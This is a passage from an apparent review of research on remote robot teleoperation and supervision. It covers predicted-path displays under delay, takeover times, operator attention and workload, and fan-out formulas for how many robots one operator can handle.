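Some of the large gains in older research probably came from a better view of the robot's surroundings. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University built a display that showed a model of the robot from above and behind, among the obstacles its sensors had detected. The display also placed the camera picture in this scene, turned to match the camera's direction. The software moved the model ahead as soon as the operator gave a command, to hide the delay.

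Ricks, Nielsen and Goodrich (2004), in *Ecological Displays for Robot Interaction*, report that 32 people finished a simulated course 17 per cent faster with this display than with a standard one. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, appear to describe the same experiment, with a one-second delay. They report that people took 15 per cent less time and had 87 per cent fewer collisions. Another eight people drove a real robot from more than 700 metres away, and took 270 seconds with the combined display and 553 without it.

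A later experiment in the 2007 paper removed the prediction. Eighteen volunteers drove a simulated robot through mazes, using either the combined scene or separate windows for video and map.

| Delay | Time saved by the combined scene | Reduction in collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 84% |
| 0.5 s | 26% | 65% |
| 1 s | 19% | 27% |

The combined scene helped even when there was no delay to correct for, so prediction cannot explain all of the benefit in the first experiment. The scene's advantage in avoiding collisions shrank as the delay grew, although prediction might be expected to help most at longer delays. Nielsen and colleagues did not test the effect of prediction separately.

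The researchers also found that people drove through a simulated maze more slowly with a map and video in separate windows than with the map alone. They suggest that the two windows competed for attention. Adding video to the same scene as the map did no harm in simulation and improved times with a real robot.

*Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a real, car-sized vehicle. Eighteen people, mostly students, drove it remotely through a course with a parking space, a tight turn, a chicane and a stop line. They used cameras alone, a raised view built from laser-scanner points, or a front camera combined with an overhead laser view. All three displays showed the predicted path, so the experiment tests which view designers should draw it on, not whether drawing it helps.

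Participants rated the combined display as the most usable. They finished in 144 seconds with it, compared with 149 for cameras alone and 168 for the laser view alone, but only the difference from the laser view was significant. Drivers averaged 1.65 collisions with the combined display and 1.53 with cameras alone, a difference well within chance, so the collision counts do not support the researchers' conclusion that the combined display "maximizes safety margins". Drivers stopped an average of 27 centimetres from the line with the combined display and 45 with cameras. The front of the vehicle should be easier to judge from above, but the researchers report a significant difference in driving performance only for time.

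### When the robot slips

Luz, Silva and Ventura (2023), in *Enhanced Teleoperation Interfaces for Multi-Second Latency Conditions*, tested a display that draws the robot's predicted path and footprint on both the camera picture and a map. Two green curves marked the edges of the path, and an outline of the robot showed its future position and heading. Thirty people used the display to search a simulated area, 15 metres on each side, for five numbered boxes. The round-trip delay was three seconds, and the robot's wheels often slipped, which the prediction did not account for.

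The footprint display did not produce the gains that Path did. Participants took 526 seconds on average, compared with 577 without any overlay, but the difference was not significant. They reported less effort, but their overall workload score did not fall significantly. They drove significantly further (145 metres instead of 112), which the researchers interpret as a sign that people kept overshooting their goals. Collisions rose from 8.6 to 11.1. The paper's conclusion lists this rise as a finding, although the difference was not significant.

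With the overlay, people drove further in slightly less time and hit more things. Average distance divided by average number of collisions was about 13 metres both with and without the overlay, so the display doesn't seem to have made each metre more dangerous.

Luz and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this. Participants gave cautious commands and drove slowly with plain video, but with the overlay they often trusted the predicted position and kept moving. When the wheels slipped, the footprint was in the wrong place, and participants often noticed too late. The video showing the slip was already a second and a half old, and a correction took another second and a half to reach the robot.

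In a third condition, participants steered a see-through model of the robot that responded immediately. The real robot then planned its own route to the model's position and avoided the obstacles it could detect. Collisions fell to 3.7, significantly fewer than with either of the other displays, and the workload score was 12 points lower than with plain video. Much of the safety gain presumably came from the robot's own obstacle avoidance. Some participants forgot about the delay and became frustrated when the real robot did not follow at once.

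In a final run, everyone could switch between this method and direct driving with the footprint overlay. They mostly chose direct driving for small adjustments and near small obstacles that the robot's sensors missed, and used the model to reach distant goals or cope with slipping. This suggests that a predicted footprint is most useful where the operator can see something the robot's sensors miss.

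### Should the display show its doubts?

Wrong predictions can lead operators to drive into something, or to stop trusting the display and so lose its benefit when it is right. There are signs of both in the experiment by Luz and colleagues. They attribute the collisions to too much trust, but a tenth of the participants preferred plain video, partly because inaccurate predictions confused them. Another 40 per cent still liked the footprint display best. The researchers did not measure trust directly, so these are interpretations of behaviour and comments.

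They argue that displays should show how uncertain a prediction is, so that operators know when to be careful. Envelope did this without improving driving, but the two experiments tested different things. Envelope's task scored time, while the problem on slippery ground was collisions. The errors also differed, because Cardinaels and colleagues tuned the disturbances so that the rover drifted noticeably but always stayed inside the cone. Path ignored the disturbances and still worked best, so drivers can evidently cope with a line that is slightly wrong, but they may not cope with one that is occasionally badly wrong. A worst-case cone for frequent, severe slipping might not help either, because it might be so wide that it covered every route through a gap.

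Cardinaels and colleagues suggest an untested compromise. The display would keep a single path but shorten it, or fade its far end, when the prediction became less reliable. The driver would still have one position to steer towards, and a shorter path would be a reason to slow down. The software could judge reliability by comparing its earlier predictions with the positions the robot later reported. But with a three-second round-trip delay, the first warning of a slip would arrive a second and a half late. To warn the driver in time, the display would need to use the slope or roughness of the ground ahead.

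### An operator who arrives cold

Operators have usually not been driving when they take over a robot. They may have just finished with another robot, and first have to find out why this one has stopped. Participants in these experiments, by contrast, had practised, knew their task and steered for minutes at a time through surroundings where nothing else moved.

The evidence applies best to remote driving, where the operator does have to steer despite a delay. Even there, experienced operators might gain less from a predicted path than novices, because they have learned to anticipate a familiar delay. In response, Cardinaels and colleagues cite a study by Louca and others in which experienced operators needed extra time to adapt when the delay changed unexpectedly. A predicted path may therefore help experienced operators most when the connection gets worse, provided the software measures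 the new delay correctly.

Predicted paths saved drivers time by replacing feedback that had not yet arrived. In remote assistance, the robot is standing still, so a prediction has little to correct. A predicted path saved drivers of a lunar rover a third of their time, but that does not show it would do the same for Schrank's participants on the blocked lane. Seeing whether the robot's body will fit might help, but none of these experiments measured that by itself.

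Some displays may work differently for someone who is only looking. Kuczma and colleagues contrast their results with an online study by Boker and Lanir, in which 150 participants viewed scenes without driving. A bird's-eye view sometimes made it harder for those participants to notice important features. Kuczma's team consider their own experiment more realistic because people controlled a real vehicle. But the online task may be closer to the work of an operator who inspects a scene and approves a plan.

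Two studies of remote assistance include the request for help. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, had 36 people monitor a car in a series of street photographs, then guide it by clicking on the road when it requested support. Participants rated two versions of the interface and sorted its elements by how necessary they were. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, asked users to think aloud while they clicked through a prototype with set commands and overlays on the street scene. Researchers can use these methods to find confusing buttons or missing information, but not to test whether an overlay prevents collisions, because a bad decision in a click-through prototype has no physical consequences.

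*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a competition in which a humanoid robot had to climb out of a car, among other tasks, and a fall would have lost the team the contest. Before approving each step, the operators watched a preview of the planned movement and checked it for problems. The engineers believe this made the team more confident and reliable. The situation resembles a takeover because the operators could study the plan before the robot moved, but this is one team's account and not a controlled comparison.

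A direct test for pavement robots would ask operators to approve or reject a mixture of good and bad plans while they were busy with another task. In some of the bad plans, a back corner of the robot would clip a skip or a lamp post. Half the operators would see only a line and half would see the full swept area, and the researchers would record bad plans approved, good plans rejected and seconds spent. The swept area ought to help operators spot the clipped corners. The test should also include obstacles that are visible on camera but missing from the robot's map, because a hurried operator might trust a swept area that looks clear and approve the plan without checking the camera image.

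## What does taking over a robot demand of a person's attention?

Before judging a robot's plan, an operator has to notice that the robot needs help, find out where it is and work out why it stopped. The operator then has to decide what to do, carry out the decision and return control to the software, and something can go wrong at any of these steps.

| Stage | What the operator does | A possible error |
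|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees or hears that a robot may need help | Missing the alert, or stepping in needlessly |
| Reorienting | Finds out where the robot is and what surrounds it | Confusing it with the last robot |
| Diagnosing | Works out why it stopped | Blaming a visible obstacle when a sensor has failed |
| Deciding | Chooses whether to wait, advise or drive | Picking a route the robot cannot follow |
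| Acting | Places waypoints or steers | Pointing the robot back towards the problem |
| Handing back | Returns control and checks that the robot copes | Leaving before the robot is past the obstacle |

Wolf and Diermeyer drew up a similar sequence from interviews with experts. The vehicle sends its request while it is still bringing itself to a safe stop, so the operator can start studying the scene early. They leave open whether the operator then has to ask for control or the vehicle hands it over automatically and waits for commands. Automatic switching saves a step, but an operator who missed it would be in charge of a vehicle without realising it. Operators could also be confused about who is in control when it returns to the software, which can happen at the operator's request, on an offer from the vehicle, or automatically. The operator then watches the vehicle drive itself before disconnecting,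 which makes the takeover longer but lets the operator notice if the vehicle gets stuck again straight away.

### How long takeovers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers inside the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of that research, measures it from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. The review cites a 2019 analysis that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

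These figures are a poor guide to remote work. A driver in a moving car has to respond quickly, can feel how the car is moving and may have glanced at the road a moment earlier. Graf points out that a remote operator does not know what the vehicle was doing before the request or why it made the request. Times for remote operators also vary with when researchers stop timing.

| Remote operator | The clock stops at | Mean time |
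|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, watching the screens | First movement or spoken response | 2.9 s |
| Truck driver, reading a tablet | First movement or spoken response | 8.2 s |
| Truck driver, watching the screens | Decision, or start of remote driving | 6.1 s |
| Truck driver, reading a tablet | Decision, or start of remote driving | 10.3 s |
| Novices, with camera pictures only | Pressing a takeover button | 17.0 s |
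| Novices, with an added display | Pressing a takeover button | 35.1 s |
| Engineers guiding a vehicle round a blocked lane | Problem solved | 58 s |

The truck figures come from *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), a trial in which a 40-tonne electric truck carried goods to a Nissan factory in north-east England with a safety driver on board. At some points on the route, the software prompted the remote driver for a "go" or "no go" decision. At others, it stopped the truck and handed over the driving. Between these points, the remote driver was either watching the screens or reading.

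The researchers conclude that reading slowed both the drivers' reactions and their decisions. Both times were measured from the same moment, so the difference between their averages gives the average time from first response to decision. This was 3.2 seconds for drivers who had been watching and 2.1 seconds for those who had been reading. On these figures, however, the whole delay arose before the first response. Some of it was the time needed to put the tablet down, although drivers may have been thinking about the decision while doing so. The paper does not state how many drivers took part, and trained ones were scarce, so the averages may reflect the habits of very few people.

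### Feeling ready before understanding

The novices in the table were 18 people in an experiment by Graf. They looked at recorded street scenes in which an obstacle or closed road had stopped an autonomous car, and pressed a button when they felt they understood the scene well enough to take over. Half the trials added a display with highlighted obstacles, a laser-scanner view, a map and the predicted paths of other road users. With this display, they took twice as long to press the button but answered 51 per cent of questions about the scene correctly, compared with 31 per cent without it.

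The display would look harmful if judged by takeover time alone. Graf's analysis suggests that it raised scores only partly by keeping people looking for longer. In what appear to be the trials with the display, each extra second went with about half a percentage point more correct answers. By that estimate, somebody who used the display for only 17 seconds would score about 44 per cent, still well above 31 per cent.

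More worryingly, people felt ready to take over when they could answer only a third to a half of the questions. Graf estimates that the average operator would need about 50 seconds to reach 60 per cent, even with the display. The participants had no other task and never drove the car, so a busy operator might do worse.

Graf next tried showing people the cause of the request instead of giving them more to look at. Software rebuilt the camera picture from the objects it had recognised, compared it with the real picture and put a warning sign wherever the two differed. Fifteen people viewed a junction blocked by road works. After seven seconds, they answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly with the warning and 10 per cent without it. After ten seconds, the scores were 80 and 38 per cent. These differences are large, but each average is based on only four or five scores. According to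 the thesis, the warning also reduced takeover time, but the experiment could not have measured this because the researchers fixed the viewing times in advance.

Questionnaire scores depend on what researchers think to ask. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) instead showed ten people videos of driving scenes. Each time a video stopped, participants described in their own words what was happening and what could happen next. Their descriptions can reveal a hazard that a questionnaire leaves out, but may omit things they noticed and didn't think worth mentioning.

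### Stepping in too soon

A robot that has stopped does not necessarily need help. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied how people tell the difference. Their 24 participants watched simulated vehicles drive around Coventry in 15-minute sessions with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Participants only had to decide when to pass a vehicle to another operator. Beside each video, a message gave the vehicle's reason for stopping and a timer showed how long it had stood still. After ten seconds, the border of the video turned amber.

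When the researchers withheld the amber border, participants stepped in more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems. Bogg and Birrell think the border had reassured people that the vehicle had detected the delay. If so, it prevented some necessary interventions as well as needless ones. The border was missing only at a vehicle's final stop in a trial, so the timing may also have had some effect.

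The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). This is partly due to the experiment's design, because stops meant to prompt an intervention lasted 51 seconds on average, compared with about 20 for all stops. But even among stops that needed no help, those where participants intervened were longer (30 seconds, compared with an average of 19). More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which participants could not see. An operator could have the same doubt about a delivery robot waiting for a slow customer, and a message such as "customer unloading" might resolve it.

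Experience may make people more patient. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about robotics and five had substantial experience. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel system by placing a waypoint. The run then stopped, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

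Novices intervened earliest. Intermediate and experienced participants usually waited until the robot had met an obstacle, closer to the point where the researchers had arranged for it to fail. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time. The robot explored more ground after an intermediate or experienced participant intervened than it did when left alone, but a novice's intervention made no reliable difference.

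The choice of waypoint mattered as well as the timing. In one tunnel system, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a passage that was too narrow, while experienced participants directed it away from the trouble. Participants could also intervene only once, so an early mistake was unusually serious because nobody could correct a bad waypoint. In a real control room, an operator who stepped in too soon could try again and would mainly lose time.

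The paper's statistics overstate the strength of the evidence on experts because they treat the 108 runs as independent, although the runs came from 27 people, only five of whom were experts. The finding on confidence also rests on ratings from only 19 people. Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, experts at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, so an employer could not rely on confidence to identify who was ready to work alone.

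### What draws the eye

An operator watching several robots on screen has to keep choosing which one to look at. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) built a tool to help operators explain these choices. Twelve untrained people watched eight minutes of recorded video of two household robots, each with three camera views, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The tool then replayed a selection of their glances, and participants explained why they had left one view and why they had moved to the next. They also marked each glance as deliberate or as a reaction to something they saw. A language model grouped the answers into habits, suggested explanations for further glances and wrote a summary. Participants could correct all of its output.

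The researchers also calculated how strongly each activity drew glances away from the other robot. If a robot spent 10 per cent of the session picking things up but drew 20 per cent of the glances while doing so, that activity would score 2. Precise movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

This is a problem for fleets, because a robot that needs help is often standing still. One participant said they got bored when a robot became stuck and looked again when it seemed to discover a new object. Participants could do nothing to help the robots, so an operator responsible for them might pay closer attention. Even so, a control room would be unwise to rely on operators to notice a motionless robot without a timer or an alert.

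Eye tracking shows where a person looked but not why, so the researchers asked participants to explain. Their answers may be wrong because they had already seen how each clip ended, and one wondered whether the replay "makes me fake remember". The researchers had also told participants to talk aloud to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked. Zhou and colleagues hope designers will use such profiles to stop one robot from distracting an operator while another does something risky, but they have not tested this. They also warn that employers could use the records for surveillance.

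An operator can look at another robot in a fraction of a second, but taking it over means reorienting and diagnosing again. The operator may still have the previous robot's surroundings in mind, and turn left because that robot had a wall on its right. Meanwhile, nobody may be watching the rest of the fleet. For this reason, equations for how many robots one person can supervise often include switching time as a separate term.

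### Measuring workload

The NASA-TLX questionnaire asks people to rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them by importance. The questionnaire is cheap and easy to use, but people fill it in afterwards and rate the task as a whole, so the ratings can miss a few seconds of overload in an otherwise calm fifteen minutes. Graf's participants gave almost the same ratings with and without the added display, although they took twice as long when they had it. They may have slowed down to keep the effort comfortable, which the ratings alone would not show.

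A second task, such as the digit comparison in Schrank's experiment, measures how much mental capacity is left over. If an operator compares the digits accurately while placing waypoints but makes mistakes with them while steering through a gap, steering probably demands more. However, people choose which task to prioritize. If one person neglects the digits and another keeps up with them but drives worse, a researcher who scores only the digits would conclude that the second person found driving less demanding. The type of second task also matters, because listening to digits does not compete for the eyes as watching a second robot's video does. Deliberately distracting an operator is also hard to justify when a real robot is among pedestrians.

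Gaze can be recorded without interrupting the operator. The truck researchers found that the remote driver's gaze rested longest on single spots during remote driving, and took this as a sign of higher workload. But steering requires a driver to keep looking at the road ahead even when the road is easy, so a steady gaze may not indicate higher workload. Gaze recordings also don't measure understanding, because a person can look at a kerb without realising that the robot is too low to climb it.

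Mental effort changes heart rate, blinking and sweating, and sweating changes how well the skin conducts electricity. Sensors can track these signals from second to second, but stress, heat, movement and conversation affect them too. The signals are therefore most convincing when they agree with other measures, which they do not always do.

### When two operators share a picture

*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these measures in one experiment. Eight pairs of people worked in a simulated nuclear power plant. In each pair, one person flew a drone that could detect radiation, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find and shut off a radiation source, then bring a rescue dummy to safety. Every pair did this under three conditions.

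| | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions per run | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay in handing over between operators | 6.6 s | 11.8 s | 17.3 s |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| NASA-TLX score | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

Pairs who sat together did better on every measure of performance with the shared display than with separate displays, but their workload was not significantly lower. Being apart raised workload, as measured by the questionnaire and by skin conductance, heart rate and blinking. Talking alone cannot explain the physical signs of higher workload, because pairs with separate displays talked the most and showed no significant rise.

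People with better spatial or gaming skills had fewer collisions and smaller skin responses, but did not report significantly lower workload on the questionnaire. A control room that used only the questionnaire would miss these differences. Relying only on skin sensors might lead it to conclude wrongly that skilled operators found the work easy.

The shared display showed views from both robots and from three fixed cameras in the building, whereas the separate displays showed each operator only the view from their own robot. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the fixed cameras and not from sharing. The experiment also had no condition in which operators were apart with separate displays, so it cannot show whether sharing reduces workload for people at different sites.

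Handover delays matter in fleets where one person monitors the robots and another solves their problems. The second person has to reorient and diagnose the problem from scratch unless the first can pass on what they have learned. A shared display could help by letting both see the same robot before the handover, but Kenan and colleagues studied pairs in which each person kept their own robot throughout, so they did not test handovers.

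### Too little to do

An operator who is steering one robot when two others send requests may be overloaded, but having too little to do can also harm performance. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), which covers the main results of the Coventry experiment, reports that people monitored best with five to seven vehicles. With only three, they tended to micro-manage, misjudging ordinary stops and needlessly passing vehicles on. These participants only monitored, so the best number would probably be lower for people who also had to solve problems.

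The experiment was busier than many real shifts would be. Each vehicle made a stop designed to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes, so someone watching three vehicles saw one roughly every three minutes, and someone watching nine saw one about every 67 seconds. Each trial lasted only 15 minutes. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. Short, busy trials therefore cannot show how well an operator would notice a problem late in a quiet night shift. Regular breaks may help, but problems would still be rare.

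Rare problems also give operators little practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate and takes away the routine work that kept their skills fresh. An operator who drives a robot only when its software has failed gets no practice on easy roads. Experience with a particular robot matters too. Jiang and colleagues' more experienced participants could be patient because they knew how the robot behaved when it was in difficulty. Simulated takeovers during quiet periods could provide some of this practice and would also break up the monotony.

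A reliable robot can also lead operators to trust it too much. In the Coventry experiment, participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when the vehicle asked for help and did not intervene 94 per cent of the time when it had not asked. They seem to have relied heavily on the vehicle's messages, but this was usually right because most stops needed no help. Measuring overtrust requires knowing how often participants intervened when a vehicle needed help but failed to ask. Bogg and Birrell included such stops but do not report them separately.

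One recommendation is that a vehicle confirm when everything is going as expected and send no message when it is unsure, so that the silence prompts the operator to look. However, an operator might also receive no message because the connection had failed or the software had not detected that the vehicle had stopped. A message stating that the vehicle is unsure would let the operator distinguish uncertainty from these failures.

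### Constant watching or calls for help?

The truck researchers conclude that remote drivers should stay continuously engaged. Their driver took 5.3 seconds longer to respond after reading than after watching. In that time, a pavement robot at walking pace would travel about 7 metres, and a car at 30 miles an hour would travel about 70 metres. If a robot depends on its operator to prevent a collision, the operator therefore has to watch it all the time and should not have to watch several others as well.

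But the truck in the trial stopped before handing over the driving. The 5.3 seconds is less than a tenth of the 58 seconds engineers took to solve the blocked-lane problem. If a robot has already stopped safely, paying someone to watch for hours to save those seconds makes little sense, especially if watching tempts them to interfere. Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants also preferred the robot to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues describe experts as more willing to step in unprompted, but their statistical test found no significant effect of expertise on this preference.

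The better argument for watching is that a robot may not call for help when it should, a danger Koopman described. In one such case in Jiang's experiment, the robot kept moving but turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. Most had no fair chance to do so, because it came late and each participant's single intervention ended the run. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that a person watching will notice a mistake when the robot keeps moving smoothly.

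For robots that can stop safely on their own, calling operators only when needed is probably the better use of attention, provided that the robot's request is not the only trigger. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the person overseeing the fleet can call in an operator when a vehicle behaves unexpectedly or its readings are inconsistent, even if the vehicle has not reported a problem. Software could make some of the same checks by alerting an operator to any robot that has made no progress towards its destination for a few minutes, such as one that keeps circling the same block without stopping or asking for help.

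## How many robots can one person supervise?

An operator who only responds to help requests can supervise several robots, because most of them are working at any given moment. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working at once, is usually estimated from two quantities. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to one robot to get it working again. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot then works acceptably without attention.

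### The basic calculation

Suppose a delivery robot works alone for 9.5 minutes, gets stuck, and needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention before it can carry on. It takes up half a minute in every ten, or 5 per cent of the operator's time. In general, each robot uses this share:

share = IT / (IT + NT)

The shares of all the robots cannot add up to more than the whole of the operator's time. If the robots are identical, the most that one operator can handle is therefore:

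fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

This formula gives 20 robots for the example. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reaches the same formula by counting visits. While one robot works alone for 9.5 minutes, the operator has time for half-minute visits to 19 others, for a total of 20 robots.

In remote driving, the robot can do very little once the operator looks away, so its neglect time is close to zero and the operator's fan-out is close to 1, however good the screen is. In remote assistance, a company can raise fan-out by improving either the robot or the operator's tools.

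| Change | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| The robot needs help every 20 minutes instead of every 10 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 40 |
| The operator solves each problem in half the time | 9.5 | 0.25 | 39 |
| Both | 19.5 | 0.25 | 79 |

A better takeover screen can thus help nearly as much as doubling the robot's independence, but it would have to be very good to halve the interaction time by itself. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) divide that time into checking the robots and choosing one, recalling its situation, working out what to do, and entering the command. Drawing the swept area should mainly help the operator work out what to do. If a new screen cut interaction time by a third, fan-out would be 29.

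Fan-out also depends on the mix of problems. With a neglect time of 9.5 minutes, it would be 12 if every call took as long to resolve as the blocked lane in Schrank's experiment, and 18 if every call took only as long as the puddle.

### What counts as working acceptably?

Crandall and colleagues define neglect time as the expected time before a robot's performance falls below a chosen threshold. Choosing the threshold is easy for a robot that either drives or stands still, but harder for one that keeps moving and takes longer and longer detours. A company that tolerates the detours will measure a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out than one that doesn't, even with identical robots.

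Slowing the robots down also raises fan-out, because a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*). If the example robot gets stuck after the same distance at any speed, halving its speed doubles its neglect time to 19 minutes and raises fan-out to 39. But 39 robots at half speed cover no more ground than 20 at full speed, so the company would gain no coverage by buying the extra 19.

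### Measuring fan-out with many robots

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept making progress. The results were consistently too high. Videos showed that this was because operators redirected robots before they reached a dead end and set short, safe goals, not trusting the robots to sort out small problems.

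The researchers therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

fan-out = AT / IT

Activity time includes any movement while the operator is attending to the robot. The example robot stands still while it gets help, so its activity time is 9.5 minutes and its fan-out by this formula is 19. The two formulas describe the same situation but count different things, since an operator in charge of 20 such robots has 19 moving and one receiving help.

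To measure fan-out directly, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. People competed in groups of eight for cash prizes, racing to find ten targets in a maze. Olsen and Wood offered prizes because some earlier participants had collected their pay without trying hard and had much lower fan-out. A short race may therefore give a higher figure than an operator could sustain for a whole shift.

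| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Better autonomy and an easier maze each raised fan-out. The last column shows the effect of the interface. The maze did not fit on the low-resolution screen, so people had to scroll, which lowered the fan-out of the planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0.

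Interaction time is hard to observe because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, and called the result "interaction effort" to avoid claiming that it was an exact time. This makes it fit the formula automatically for any one type of robot. All three types had the same controls, so the real test is whether interaction effort stays the same across them. On the normal screen it did not differ significantly, although eight people may have been too few to reveal small differences.

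Scrolling raised interaction effort by 25 to 46 per cent and made it unequal across robot types, with the simplest robots requiring the most. With a fan-out barely above 1, people were mostly entering commands and doing little planning, so an awkward screen slowed almost everything they did. Interaction time therefore depends on both the interface and the work the robots leave to the operator.

### Measuring it with one robot

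Crandall and colleagues developed a method for estimating how many robots one person can supervise without using a whole fleet. An operator guides a robot through a maze and clicks a button when ready to leave the robot. The software then assigns a second task, either arithmetic or guiding another robot, and locks the operator out of the first robot for a random time. When the operator returns, the software records how quickly the first robot recovers.

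Throughout, the software compares how fast the robot is approaching its goal with how fast it could approach at top speed. Averaging these comparisons over many absences gives one curve for how performance falls during neglect and another for how it recovers during interaction. Once the researchers choose an acceptable level of performance, they can read neglect time and interaction time off the curves. Because the software sets the length of each absence, distrustful operators cannot cut it short, as they did in Olsen and Wood's experiments.

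Forty students tested three ways of controlling a simulated robot: steering with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, and giving it a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect in a moderately complex maze, the robot was still working at about 40 per cent of capacity with waypoints, but at or near zero with the other two methods.

Eight people then used the junction and waypoint methods to control a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the second task. The waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better, but this time it performed worse than the junction robot while the operator was attending to it. Errors in its estimated position sometimes made it put waypoints in the wrong place. A fan-out based on simulation would not have reflected this weaker performance.

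The researchers also tested whether measurements of this kind could predict a team's performance. They used data from 13 people to predict how long someone would take to collect nine goals with three robots, then had another 24 people do it. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed a lot of guidance, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest.

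This worked because any robot could collect any goal. The formula assumes each robot has its own job, which is roughly true of delivery robots that have already picked up their orders. Before pickup, a dispatcher could give a stuck robot's order to another robot and leave the stuck one for later.

### Too many calls at once

A fan-out of 20 leaves the operator with no spare time, so it works only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, robots sometimes need help at the same time. Even with ten of the example robots, half the theoretical maximum, more than a third of requests for help would arrive while the operator was busy, assuming the robots get stuck independently. Bad weather or a street closure would make this worse by stopping several robots at once.

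*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below that level would limit the example operator to 14 robots. How much spare time to pay for depends on wages and the cost of making robots wait.

Unnecessary checks also take time. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out that the standard fan-out measure ignores false alarms. If the operator made one unnecessary 30-second check for every genuine problem, each robot would take a tenth of the operator's time, and fan-out would fall from 20 to 10.

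### Switching between robots

Crandall and colleagues extended the basic formula to mixed teams. One person can manage a team if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to help all the others:

NT of each robot ≥ total IT of all the other robots

This test gives the same answer as before for identical robots, but it can be too strict for mixed teams. Suppose an operator has nine of the example robots and a tenth that also needs 30 seconds of help per visit but can work alone for only 3 minutes. Helping the other nine takes 4.5 minutes, which is longer than the tenth can work alone, so the team fails the test. But all ten together need only 59 per cent of the operator's time. The operator could manage them by returning to the tenth robot halfway through each round.

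The test also leaves out the time it takes to switch. Crandall and colleagues found that a robot's performance can keep falling while the returning operator reorients. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, note that Goodrich and others later extended the model to include this cost. A simple way to do so is to add a switching time, S, to every visit. For identical robots, the formula becomes:

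fan-out = (NT + IT) / (IT + S)

A switching time of 10 seconds lowers the example's fan-out from 20 to 15. It also changes how improving the robot compares with improving the screen.

| Change | Fan-out without switching time | Fan-out with 10 s of switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 |
| The robot needs help half as often | 40 | 30 |
| Interaction time halves | 39 | 23 |
| Interaction time and switching time both halve | 39 | 29 |

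A screen that only speeds up waypoint placement is now worth much less than a robot that needs help half as often. To be worth nearly as much, the screen also has to help the operator understand the situation of the robot they have just switched to faster, perhaps by showing a short clip of the moments before the robot stopped.

Many researchers already include reorientation when they measure interaction time, so adding a separate switching time to the formula would count it twice. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements which drone a person was working on, but not when that person had finished reorienting and begun to solve the problem.

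### Waiting for attention

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the formula instead:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

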